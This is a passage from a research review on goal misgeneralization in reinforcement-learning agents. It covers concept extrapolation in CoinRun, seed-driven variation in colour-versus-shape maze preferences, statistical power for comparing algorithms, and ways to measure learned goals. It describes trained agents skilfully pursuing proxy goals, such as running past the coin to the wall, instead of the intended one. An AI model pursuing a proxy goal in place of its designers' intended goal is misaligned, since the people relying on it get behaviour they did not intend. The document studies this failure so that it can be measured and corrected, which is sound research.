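Concept extrapolation gives the agent evidence from the test levels. Armstrong and colleagues developed it to fix the failure of the third CoinRun agent described earlier, which they had also trained. As they explain in *CoinRun*, their new agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 test levels, moving mainly to the right, and saved what it saw in the first 50 steps of each. The saved data covered at most 2,500 time steps and included no information about reward.

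An algorithm called ACE compared the new images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. ACE belongs to a family of methods that look for several explanations of the same data, and here it produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and choose the one for the coin. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on test levels, using the chosen candidate in place of the real reward.

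This agent, trained on the candidate the person chose, collected the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 new test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. Another version maximized the average of the two candidates, without the person's choice. It collected the coin in 65.42% of levels, so about half the improvement did not require that choice. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the agent trained on the chosen candidate turned back for the coin. That behavior is stronger evidence of a changed goal than the average score.

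The best agent still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels, although the paper's full title refers to "solving" goal misgeneralization. Some of these misses may have occurred because the agent died, not because it retained some of the old goal. The extra practice on test levels may also have helped, although it lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training. A control agent could practise for the same number of steps but be rewarded for reaching the right-hand end, the other candidate goal. If it also collected more coins, practice would explain part of the gain.

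Concept extrapolation changes the training data and replaces the reward. The person's choice also adds direct information about the intended goal. The method may change the agent's input too, because the new agent used the last two images and a bar that marked its action. Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE as independent of the type of model, so a researcher could in principle combine it with different update rules, but ACE is proprietary and the paper does not describe it in enough detail for others to repeat the experiment.

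### Giving the agent its goal in words

Language-conditioned training is aimed more directly at inductive bias. In Giulio Starace's 2023 master's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, the agent receives a written instruction, such as "go to the key", and chooses its actions based on both the instruction and its observations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this as an attempt to shift the agent's inductive bias towards the intended goal.

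An instruction can have this effect only if the agent connects the words to the right things. If every CoinRun training level came with the words "get the coin", an agent could ignore them and move right without losing any reward. To follow the instruction, it would need to have learned what "coin" means elsewhere, either from other tasks in which coins are not always at the right-hand end or from a language model trained on text. The approach therefore changes the network's input and usually the training data as well. The agent's bias in the new task comes partly from evidence in earlier ones.

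Starace's code, listed on the software index Ecosyste.ms, includes a modified version of BabyAI, a collection of gridworld tasks with written instructions. BabyAI is not one of the original testbeds, so success there would not show whether instructions change what agents do in CoinRun. A direct test would be to train two groups of agents on the same CoinRun levels, one with meaningful instructions and one with arbitrary symbols. If only the first group followed the coin, the difference would be due to the meaning of the instructions.

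In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn et al. used a simple environment in which they could explicitly specify some goals to the agent but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for reasons the researchers could not explain. They suggest that subtle features of the environment may act as unintended instructions. They did not repeat Starace's experiment, but if they are right, an agent given a written goal could still respond to other cues that happened to accompany it in training.

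## How much does the learned goal vary when only the random seed changes?

The best evidence on how much the seed alone can change an agent's goal comes from a maze experiment that separates colour from shape. Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, so it had to choose between the colour and the shape of its old target. Excluding mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

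The training reward cannot explain this choice, because the only target in training was both yellow and a line.

If the 102 mazes were independent tests of a single agent, a 95% confidence interval for its preference would run from about 82% to 94%. That interval would not show how much the preference varies between agents that PPO trains from different seeds. Langosco and colleagues say the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across multiple seeds, but they do not say how many.

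### What the agent could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to reproduce the result with the same PPO code, settings and network, and found that the lines and gems were sometimes missing from the images the agent receives. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares wide, each square shrinks to two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, lines vanished completely about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time.

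An agent with no preference could therefore seem to prefer the gem. Suppose the two objects vanish independently, and the agent goes to whichever one it can see, picking at random if it sees both or neither. It would see only the gem in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of mazes and both or neither in 50%, so it would reach the gem in 40% + 25% = 65% of mazes. The observed 89% is well above this, so visibility probably doesn't explain the whole preference, but it could explain a good part of it.

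The yellow line and the yellow gem were also slightly different shades, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze without these flaws. It is always five squares wide and has no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the lines and gems in colours whose red, green and blue channels are each either fully on or fully off. The first agent they trained to reach a yellow line in this maze also preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

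A training run now took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. For each agent in each test, they recorded its preference, which was the share of episodes in which it reached a given object first, and its skill, which was the average length of an episode. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random needed 96.

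When one of the objects was invisible, an agent heading for the visible one still stepped on the invisible one first about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore treat a score of 80%, rather than 100%, as a full preference.

### The same agents, tested with different colours

In one experiment, 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line, with only the random seed differing between runs, and each was tested on the same 1,000 new levels. When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem and remained skilful. Several others were just as skilful but preferred neither object.

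They then replaced the red line with a green one and retested the same 100 agents. Many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, and most remained skilful. In this test, the seed alone could determine whether a competent agent appeared to follow shape or colour.

The researchers explain this by the way the agent receives colour. Each image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one per channel, and pure yellow is red and green together. On a black background, the objects look like this in each channel:

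| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |

An agent can find the training target using the red channel, the green channel or both, and the reward is the same in each case. An agent that relies on the green channel detects only the gem when it has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, so it goes to the gem and appears to follow colour. If the line is green instead, the agent detects both objects, and the line looks exactly like the training target. The agent may then choose the line and appear to follow shape, although nothing about it has changed. An agent that relies on the red channel would do the reverse.

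The first 100 agents had trained on textured backgrounds, whose colours are spread unevenly over the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected this unevenness explained why the red line and the green line gave such different results. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines were much more alike. Given a choice between the two lines, roughly equal numbers of the new agents preferred each. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels.

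If the explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They generally did, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem. It may have learned both the shape and the colour, and given more weight to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the target. Because the agents had no choice of channel, the researchers expected no misgeneralization. Yet when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents went for each, and the researchers say they cannot explain why. When the agents chose between a red line and a green one, they picked the red line more than 80% of the time, which is more often than if they had simply ignored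 the green line. The researchers suggest that the agents may have taken green and blue lines for walls. Yellow contains green, so some agents may have avoided the yellow line for the same reason, but nobody has tested this.

The choice of channel therefore explains much of the apparent preference for colour, but not all the variation between seeds. The seed set both the network's initial weights and the training levels. Repeating the runs with the same levels but different initial weights would show which of the two matters more.

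### One agent in 512

To look for rarer behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, so agents can learn the task in more ways. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects, on 1,000 levels per pair.

Only one of the 512 agents, named Agent-439 after its seed, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilful. Two others did not prefer a white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

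Agent-439 was tested on 1,000 levels, so its preference is very unlikely to be a chance result of the test. The frequency of such agents is much less certain. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Even this range is too narrow, because the researchers found Agent-439 by searching 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, which was likely to turn something up. If the true rate is 1 in 512, a study with ten seeds has only a 2% chance of including such an agent.

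### Preferences that come from the image

Someone comparing two studies could easily mistake an effect of the images for an effect of the algorithm. In a study by Brown and Young, PPO agents tended to follow shape more than colour, the opposite of the 2022 result. Brown and Young's mazes look different, with each object filling a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and their network has a different design. If they had used DQN instead of PPO, a reader might have concluded that PPO favours colour and DQN favours shape.

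Even within Brown and Young's study, the preference for shape or colour depended on the object. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. An agent trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Their model of the agents' choices gives each feature a strength, which measures how much it drives generalization. The strength is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, which matches the behaviour of both agents. Black, the colour of the maze walls, is the weakest colour at 1.6.

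Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, which they list as a limitation. They argue that their many combinations of training goals serve a similar purpose to extra seeds. Their argument is reasonable for averages over many agents and for the fitted strengths, which use all 298 agents. But the direct comparison between the cross and the diamond involves only two agents, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

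Using identical images for both algorithms would not remove the problem entirely. Suppose agents trained with algorithm A rely on the green channel in 80% of runs, and agents trained with algorithm B do so in 50%. In a test with a red line and a yellow gem, A's agents would choose the gem more often than B's, and A would seem to produce a preference for colour. With a green line, A's agents would choose the line more often, and A would seem to produce a preference for shape. The algorithms would actually differ in how often their agents rely on the green channel, so a researcher who ran only one of the tests would describe the difference wrongly.

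### How many seeds a comparison needs

A difference between two algorithms is informative only if it is larger than the differences that chance produces between groups of runs of the same algorithm. This applies even when the difference looks large, such as when agents learn the proxy in 9 of 10 runs with one algorithm and in 5 of 10 with the other.

Fisher's exact test checks how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven. In total, 14 of the 20 runs learned the proxy. If the algorithm made no difference, every way of distributing those 14 among the 20 runs would be equally likely, and there are 38,760 ways. In 5,460 of them, one of the algorithms gets at least nine:

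p = 5,460 / 38,760 ≈ 0.14

Chance alone would therefore produce such a gap about one time in seven, well above the usual threshold of one in twenty. With ten seeds per algorithm, if the second learned the proxy in five runs, the first would have to learn it in all ten for the result to fall below that threshold (p ≈ 0.03).

With 20 seeds each and the same proportions, 18 against 10, p falls to about 0.014. But real results vary around the true rates, so a researcher planning a study should ask how likely it is to detect the difference. If the true rates are 90% and 50%, a study with ten seeds per algorithm has only about a 30% chance of reaching p < 0.05. With 20 seeds the chance is about 74%, and with 25 it is about 83%. Smaller differences need many more runs:

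| True rates of learning the proxy | Seeds per algorithm for roughly an 80% chance of p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 25 |
| 70% and 50% | 100 |
| 60% and 50% | 410 |

For these figures, each run counts as either having learned the proxy or not. Many agents in the colour-and-shape maze fell in between, so comparing their percentages would use more of the information. With only ten runs per algorithm, that comparison would still rest on ten numbers for each.

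### Why episodes cannot replace runs

A large number of test episodes can't make up for a small number of training runs, even though episodes take much less compute. Suppose a researcher trains one agent with each of two algorithms and tests both agents in 1,000 mazes. One goes to the gem in 800 mazes and the other in 200. The two agents clearly differ, but two agents trained with the same algorithm and different seeds can differ just as much, so the result is almost no evidence of a difference between the algorithms.

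The standard error of an algorithm's average preference (the typical size of its chance error) shows why. With R runs and N test episodes per run, it is approximately

√(B/R + W/(RN))

where B is the variance between runs and W is the variance between episodes of the same run. More episodes shrink only the second term.

If an algorithm's agents go to the gem 80% of the time in half of all runs and 20% in the other half, the variance between runs (B) is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance within runs (W) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With 10 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the standard error of the average rate is about 9.5 percentage points. A researcher who treated the 10,000 episodes as independent would calculate 0.5 points, making the result look 19 times as precise as it is. Even unlimited testing of the same ten agents would leave the error at about 9.5 points.

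How researchers summarize their runs matters as well as how many they do, because a summary can hide that some agents learned one goal and the rest learned another. Shah and colleagues summarized their runs in three ways. All three are reasonable for demonstrating that goal misgeneralization happens, but each would cause problems in a comparison of algorithms.

For Tree Gridworld, "Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" shows one randomly picked run and does not report how many other seeds were checked. If 30% of an algorithm's runs behaved differently from the rest, a single random run would miss this 70% of the time.

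The Monster Gridworld results exclude the best and worst of ten seeds. Suppose that once the monsters are gone, nine agents keep collecting the now useless shields and the tenth switches to apples. The tenth would probably earn the most reward and be excluded as the best seed. The remaining eight would all have the same goal, so a failure rate of 90% would look like 100%.

The reported CoinRun reward is an average over ten seeds. An average of 5 points could come from ten agents that each collect half the coins, or from five that collect every coin and five that collect none. The algorithm reliably produces a mixed goal in the first case, but in the second it produces one of two clear goals, depending on the seed.

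Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoided this ambiguity by plotting each agent as a dot, with its preference on one axis and its average episode length on the other. A split population then appears as two clusters, and an agent that has lost its skill stands apart from both.

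## How can a learned goal be measured fairly across different algorithms?

Researchers usually begin with the reward agents earn in the test. In CoinRun, however, a low score can come from a lack of skill as well as a wrong goal, and an agent that ignores the coin still sometimes hits it by accident.

In some games, the score distinguishes an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal from one that has lost its skill. Shah and colleagues describe a 3D game in which an agent has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. In training, the agent learns to follow an expert bot that visits them correctly. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and collected more and more negative reward. When they flipped the agent's view vertically instead, it got stuck. Doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 in this game, so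 a heavily negative score takes skill. CoinRun has no negative rewards, so its scores cannot separate the two failures this way.

### The agents-and-devices test

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization depends on whether a goal explains the agent's path. The method comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turned an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a calculation. An observer can describe any system as an agent that pursues a goal or as a device that reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, but a Go program is easier to predict as an agent, because "its goal is to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its network's weights.

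The test compares how well each kind of description predicts a path τ, the sequence of states and actions in one episode:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

In the first formula, R is a possible goal, η_agt(R) is the observer's prior probability for that goal, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with that goal would take path τ. The second formula has the corresponding terms for each possible device d. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its test paths. The observer can also rank the goals by their probability given the path, which is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

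Langosco and colleagues tried the test in a 20-by-20 gridworld. The possible goals were all the accessible squares, plus the true goal wherever it happened to be. A device could respond only to its last move and the type of square in front of it. The results were as follows, with smaller values of −log p meaning a better prediction:

| Type of path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
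|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old position (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path mostly random (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classified all four types as intended, but the researchers generated the paths with simple rules rather than trained networks. The misgeneralizing path is the shortest route to the old goal. The capability-failure path is random for 50 steps, or until it crosses a memorized route, which it then follows. The experiment therefore shows that the test can tell a perfect navigator from a near-random walker, but most trained agents fall in between.

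The result for the random walker is also fairly weak, since a probability of 0.0674 means odds of about 14 to 1 in favour of a device. Orseau and colleagues got a similar value, 0.08, for a path of 100 random moves, which neither description predicted well. A value in this range may mean only that the behaviour is noisy.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that applying the definition is difficult in practice because sensible prior probabilities for the goals are hard to choose and the computation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. For their arcade games, they inferred the goals from the agents' behaviour instead.

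### How the assumed agent can favour one algorithm

To calculate p_agt(τ | R), the observer needs a model of how an agent with goal R behaves. The gridworld test used an ε-greedy model, in which the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action the rest of the time. The calculation averages over all values of ε. If there are four actions and exactly one is best at each step, a path of T steps with k mistakes has the likelihood

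(1/3)^k / ((T + 1) · C(T, k))

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. An agent that walks 20 steps straight to the corner gets 1/21. An agent with the same goal that makes two wrong moves and undoes them takes 24 steps and gets 1/62,100. The first path is what we might expect from a DQN agent that always takes its highest-valued action, and the second from a PPO agent that samples its actions.

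Noise does not always change whether a path is classified as an agent's or a device's, because it makes the path harder to predict under either hypothesis. In one example from Orseau and colleagues, a path took 66 steps to reach a target 36 steps away and was still classified as an agent's. But enough noise does change the classification, as it did for the random walker. An algorithm could therefore show fewer cases of goal misgeneralization just because its agents act more randomly.

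The kind of noise the model assumes also matters. An ε-greedy model treats all mistakes as equally likely, which suits DQN agents that explore this way. A PPO agent probably makes most of its mistakes where two actions look about equally good. The maximum entropy model, an alternative that Langosco and colleagues mention, may fit PPO better. In that model, a path's probability grows exponentially with its total reward, so mistakes that lose more reward are rarer.

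An agent with memory could pose a different problem, because it might visit the empty corner, remember that nothing was there, and go on to the cheese. No single goal square explains this path. Orseau and colleagues tested a path that headed for one balloon and then changed to another. Its −log likelihood, where lower means a better fit, was 92.1 for agents with one fixed goal, 64.5 for devices and 30.3 for agents that may switch goals. The path therefore counted as an agent's only if the model allowed switching. The gridworld test of Langosco and colleagues did not allow it.

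The choice of devices can even affect the standard example of goal misgeneralization. Suppose an agent moves right 20 times along an empty corridor. Under the formula of Orseau and colleagues, a device that meets the same situation each time and always moves right gets a likelihood of 1/1,771. An agent whose goal is the end of the corridor gets 1/21, but if that goal is one of 100 equally likely squares, it contributes only 1/2,100 to p_agt. These values are so close that the test can hardly distinguish a goal from a habit. Obstacles help, because a simple device cannot predict the detours. But in CoinRun, a PPO agent that continues through the passable wall might look more like a device than a DQN agent that stops there, even if both miss the same coins.

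*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that adjusts to each agent's noise. It models the agent as choosing actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × value), where β = 0 means random choice and a large β means nearly always taking the best action. It then finds the β that best predicts the agent's actions, and scores the agent by how much better the model predicts them than random guessing does.

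In their example, a mouse can go towards the cheese or away from it. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. Fitting β lets the observer recognize the noisy mouse's goal, but its score is still much lower. If the same network produced both mice, one by greedy choice and the other by sampling, their goal-directedness scores would differ greatly even though the learned preference was identical.

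It is therefore safer to compare one agent's scores for the cheese and the corner than to compare scores across agents. But a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always seeks it, so researchers have to check the sign of β. Easier goals also score lower. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small gridworld, an optimal agent's score for reaching it fell, because more policies would have reached it anyway. In CoinRun, this could make "reach the end" look like a weaker goal than "reach the coin" for reasons unrelated to the agent. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that computing the measure may be intractable in larger environments.

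Other ways to measure goal-directedness need similar choices. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a ratio of how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. If PPO generated the more goal-directed policies, the ratio might favor PPO agents. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference, so there may be no neutral choice.

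One solution is to give each algorithm its own model of an agent. Langosco and colleagues mention that p_agt(τ | R) could come from agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue R, but they consider this intractable because it would require training for every possible goal. Comparing two known goals requires far less training. A researcher could use DQN to train some reference agents with reward for the coin and others with reward for reaching the end, then check which group the DQN agent under test resembles. PPO agents would be compared with PPO references. Each reference would then have the noise, memory and planning typical of its algorithm. The main drawback is the compute required, about 30 GPU-hours per run for the original arcade agents.

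### Return under the proxy reward

A simpler measure is the return an agent would earn if the game rewarded the proxy goal. Shah and colleagues use a related criterion to choose their examples, attributing a goal to a system only if it scores nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task. A weak algorithm's agents might never meet this standard, even if they pursue the proxy consistently.

Suppose algorithm A's agents go to the corner in 90 of 100 mazes and to the cheese in 10. Algorithm B's agents go to the corner in 45 and the cheese in 5, and run out of time in the other 50. B's proxy return is half of A's, but when they reach either the corner or the cheese, both algorithms' agents choose the corner 90% of the time. This percentage is a fairer measure of preference than proxy return. It could still mislead if B's agents finish only the shortest mazes, so researchers should also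 compare the agents on mazes that both finish.

An agent can earn proxy return without pursuing the proxy goal. An agent with very noisy actions may touch the corner by accident. An agent with memory may look in the corner first and then fetch the cheese, earning both rewards if the game continues. Recording how directly the agent went to the corner and to the cheese helps with both problems. For an agent that plans, the researcher should repeat the test with different amounts of search, since a longer search may find cheese that a shorter one misses.

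The measure also works only if the researcher has guessed the right proxy. An agent that skilfully pursues some other goal will score low on both rewards and look incompetent. MacDermott and colleagues' method can search a whole class of possible goals for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour, but if a neural network represents the goals, the search may miss the best one.

### Scores on non-distinguishing levels

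Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that their agents were competent by measuring return on non-distinguishing levels. A wrong goal does not lower the return on these levels, so a low return suggests a lack of skill.

The check assumes that the same skills are enough on the test levels. The scripted capability failure in the gridworld shows how this assumption can fail. If the start and goal stay in their training positions, an agent that has memorized a route earns a perfect score, but it fails when it starts somewhere else. Similarly, an agent may be good at reaching the upper right corner of a maze but unable to reach the lower left.

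A check on familiar levels could favour some algorithms over others. An agent with memory might learn a fixed sequence of moves that works only on those levels. A planner might do well there because its learned model is accurate, but do badly on levels that look new. Action noise does less harm in open rooms than beside lava, so a noisy agent may pass the check and then fail on harder test levels.

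It also helps to train separate reference agents with the same algorithm on distinguishing levels only. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat these agents' scores as the highest one can expect, since some of their test levels have no solution. Low scores from the reference agents would show that the algorithm cannot master the test levels even with the right training. High scores would show that the algorithm can learn the necessary skills, but not that the agent under test has learned them.

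### Choice tests

A choice between two objects tests an agent's preference directly, provided that both are equally visible and equally easy to reach. A general lack of skill then affects both options about equally. If an agent never reaches either object, the test does not show which it prefers, so researchers need a third category for "neither".

The choice of which mazes to exclude can bias the result. In the test between a yellow gem and a red line, Langosco and colleagues excluded mazes where the line blocked the way to the gem, but they do not mention excluding those where the gem blocked the way to the line. If the gem blocked the way in 10 of their 102 mazes, removing these would lower the agent's 89% preference for the gem only to about 88%. But with those mazes included, an agent with no preference would reach the gem first in about 56 of the 102 mazes, or 55%, and seem to prefer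 it slightly.

Action noise pulls the results towards an even split, so the researcher should test both greedy and sampled actions for every algorithm that allows both. An agent with memory can turn back after a wrong move, so the first object it touches is a better guide to its goal than its first step.

Planning can make a learned goal harder to identify. Some planners propose targets for themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), correcting false estimates in such agents reduces both capability failures and goal misgeneralization. A planner might pass over the coin because it wrongly estimates that it can't reach it, and an observer would see the same behaviour as in an agent that pursues the end wall. Placing the coin and the wall at equal distances, along equally difficult routes,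 makes this less likely.

### Brief retraining

None of these measures directly tests whether an agent that ignores the coin could collect it. Shah and colleagues provide a basis for such a test by defining capability in terms of how little tuning a system needs to perform a task. They treat behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system already performs the task without tuning.

A researcher could retrain each agent on levels with randomly placed coins and count the steps until it reaches a set score. Suppose a new agent trained with the same algorithm needs 100 million steps. If the retrained agent needs 2 million, it probably had most of the skill already, but if it needs 60 million, it probably did not. Comparing each agent with a new one from its own algorithm partly corrects for differences in how fast the algorithms learn.

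However, retraining speed also depends on the agent's current behaviour and its learning algorithm. A PPO agent with almost no action noise may run past every coin, though it could easily reach one, and so never receive the reward that would change its behaviour. A DQN agent that keeps its old experience may go on learning from levels where moving right was always rewarded. A planner may adapt quickly if only its reward predictor has to change, or slowly if its model of the game is also wrong.

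An agent that already tends to pursue the coin will probably learn to follow it faster too, so this version of the test doesn't separate goal from skill. Retraining agents to reach a new object that resembles neither the coin nor the wall, but is placed where coins appear in the test, would give a cleaner measure of skill. Starting every agent with the same set of demonstrations would reduce the differences caused by exploration.

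### How low is a low reward?

Marklund and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but do not define low reward. Shah and colleagues also set no formal reference value, although they show a random policy's results in two of their games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret, which measures how far reward falls short of the optimum but not whether the shortfall matters.

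Marklund and colleagues propose two reference values. The baseline value V₀ is the expected return if nobody deploys an agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected return of a very simple course of events that has no connection with what people want, such as a world whose state is random at each moment. They call a performance V catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀

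In the example gridworld, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5, meaning it has undone at least half the benefit that would have existed without it.

These values do not transfer well to the testbeds. Without an agent, the return in CoinRun is zero, and no agent can do worse. A scale with two fixed points is still useful, but a random agent may be a poor choice for the lower point. Marklund and colleagues warn that random actions are nearly harmless in some environments and very damaging in others. In CoinRun, a random agent would also rarely get far enough to hit a coin by accident, whereas a skilled agent that ignores coins hits many.

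A better lower point for CoinRun is the same agent's score with the coin hidden, V_hidden. The upper point could be the score of agents trained by the same algorithm on levels with randomly placed coins, V_trained. An agent's score on the test levels then becomes

(V − V_hidden) / (V_trained − V_hidden)

This has the same form as the affinity measure in Tree Gridworld. Suppose agent A scores 4 points, against 3.5 with the coin hidden and 9 for its reference agents, so its scaled score is 0.5/5.5, or about 0.09. Agent B scores 3 points, against 1 with the coin hidden and 5 for its reference agents, so its scaled score is 2/4, or 0.5. B earns less reward, but seeing the coin makes much more difference to its score. If V_trained is barely above V_hidden, the scaled score is not meaningful, because the algorithm cannot play the test levels well enough to reveal a goal.

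### A set of measures to use together

Three of these measures cover each other's weaknesses: which object the agent reaches first in matched choice levels, its scaled score, and how quickly it retrains to reach a new object. The likely explanations for the main combinations of results are:

| First object reached | Scaled score | Retraining for a new object | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
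| Mostly the intended one | High | Fast | Intended goal, with the skill to pursue it |
| Mostly the proxy | Near zero | Fast | Proxy goal, despite having the skill for the intended one |
| Mostly the proxy | Near zero | Slow | Proxy-seeking behaviour, but skill for the intended goal is unproven |
| Often neither | Low or unstable | Slow | Lack of skill, with no conclusion about the goal |
| Often neither | Near zero | Fast | Possibly a goal that the researcher has not thought of |

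Suppose algorithm A's agents reach the proxy first in 80% of choice levels and algorithm B's agents do so in 30%. If both groups retrain equally fast relative to new agents, and the gap remains whether actions are greedy or sampled, the best explanation is that the groups have different goals. If B's agents retrain much more slowly, the researcher could train them for longer or compare them with earlier versions of A's agents that match their skill.

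## What would a systematic comparison across algorithms require?

The CoinRun experiments with PPO and V-MPO differed in update rule, network, optimizer and training levels, so their results cannot show which difference mattered. A better experiment would train every combination of several algorithms and several networks on the same levels, with many seeds. It would also have to account for differences between the algorithms' objectives, which can exist even when the algorithms receive the same reward.

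### Crossing algorithms with networks

PPO and V-MPO are closely related. Comparing PPO, the value-based DQN, the planner MuZero and evolution strategies would cover much more of the range of learning algorithms. A fifth algorithm could use a three-factor rule, a type of learning rule from neuroscience in which each connection changes according to the activity of the two units it joins and a single reward signal sent to the whole network. PPO, DQN and MuZero normally use backpropagation instead, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error.

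The three-factor learner may fail to master even a simple maze. The experiment would then provide no evidence about its goal, leaving four algorithms to compare.

Each algorithm should train at least two kinds of network, for example a convolutional one and a fully connected one. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns about cheese in the corner partly carries over to cheese elsewhere. The first layer of a fully connected network has separate weights for each square. In Cheese in the Corner, the gridworld version of the corner maze, there are 169 squares, and if every training level has the cheese in the corner, the other 168 never contain it. Backpropagation changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its input, so the weights for cheese on those squares keep their random initial values. Evolution strategies would change them anyway, because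 each update moves every weight towards the random variations that scored well, even if that weight had no effect on the score. Agents trained by the two algorithms might then react differently to cheese in a new place, for a reason that largely wouldn't apply to a convolutional network.

A comparison that crosses algorithms with networks can separate their effects. Suppose agents go to the corner instead of the cheese at these made-up rates:

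| | Convolutional | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 90% | 60% |
| DQN | 70% | 40% |

Switching from PPO to DQN lowers the rate by 20 points with either network. A researcher who compared only convolutional PPO agents with fully connected DQN agents would find a 50-point gap and might attribute all of it to the algorithm. If the rate for fully connected DQN agents were 80% instead of 40%, switching to DQN would lower the rate with the convolutional network and raise it with the fully connected one, so the researcher could not report a general effect of the algorithm.

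Testing five algorithms on two networks, with 20 seeds per combination, takes 200 runs. Twenty runs per combination are enough to detect only large differences, such as 90% against 50%. If the effect of the algorithm does not depend on the network, the researcher can pool the runs from both networks and compare 40 runs per algorithm.

### The same reward, different objectives

The discount factor γ can cause the first difference. A 20-step detour to collect keys multiplies the value of a later reward by γ²⁰. With γ = 0.999 the reward loses about 2% of its value, and with γ = 0.99 it loses about 18%.

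This can change the best policy. Suppose an agent in Keys and Chests can either fetch one key at a time or collect two keys before opening any chest, and each chest is worth 1 point:

| Plan | Chests opened after | Return, γ = 0.999 | Return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key at a time | 10 and 50 steps | 1.941 | 1.509 |
| Both keys first | 20 and 38 steps | 1.943 | 1.500 |

Collecting both keys first is better with γ = 0.999 and worse with γ = 0.99. If two algorithms were compared, one using each value, an observer who counted the keys agents carry might conclude that the algorithm with γ = 0.999 had taught its agents to value keys for their own sake. The differences here are small enough that trained agents might miss them, but longer detours would make them larger.

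Giving every algorithm the same γ removes this problem but creates a smaller one. At γ = 0.999, the values of neighbouring actions are almost equal, which makes DQN's task harder. Evolution strategies usually maximize the total undiscounted score, so the researcher would have to score them on the discounted return instead. A reasonable plan is to use 0.999 throughout and repeat the largest contrast at 0.99.

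Reward normalization needs the same care. Langosco and colleagues used it in their PPO runs. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard PPO implementation that keeps a running discounted sum of rewards and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of that sum. As an agent starts to succeed more often, the standard deviation tends to rise, so the same coin gives a smaller normalized reward later in training.

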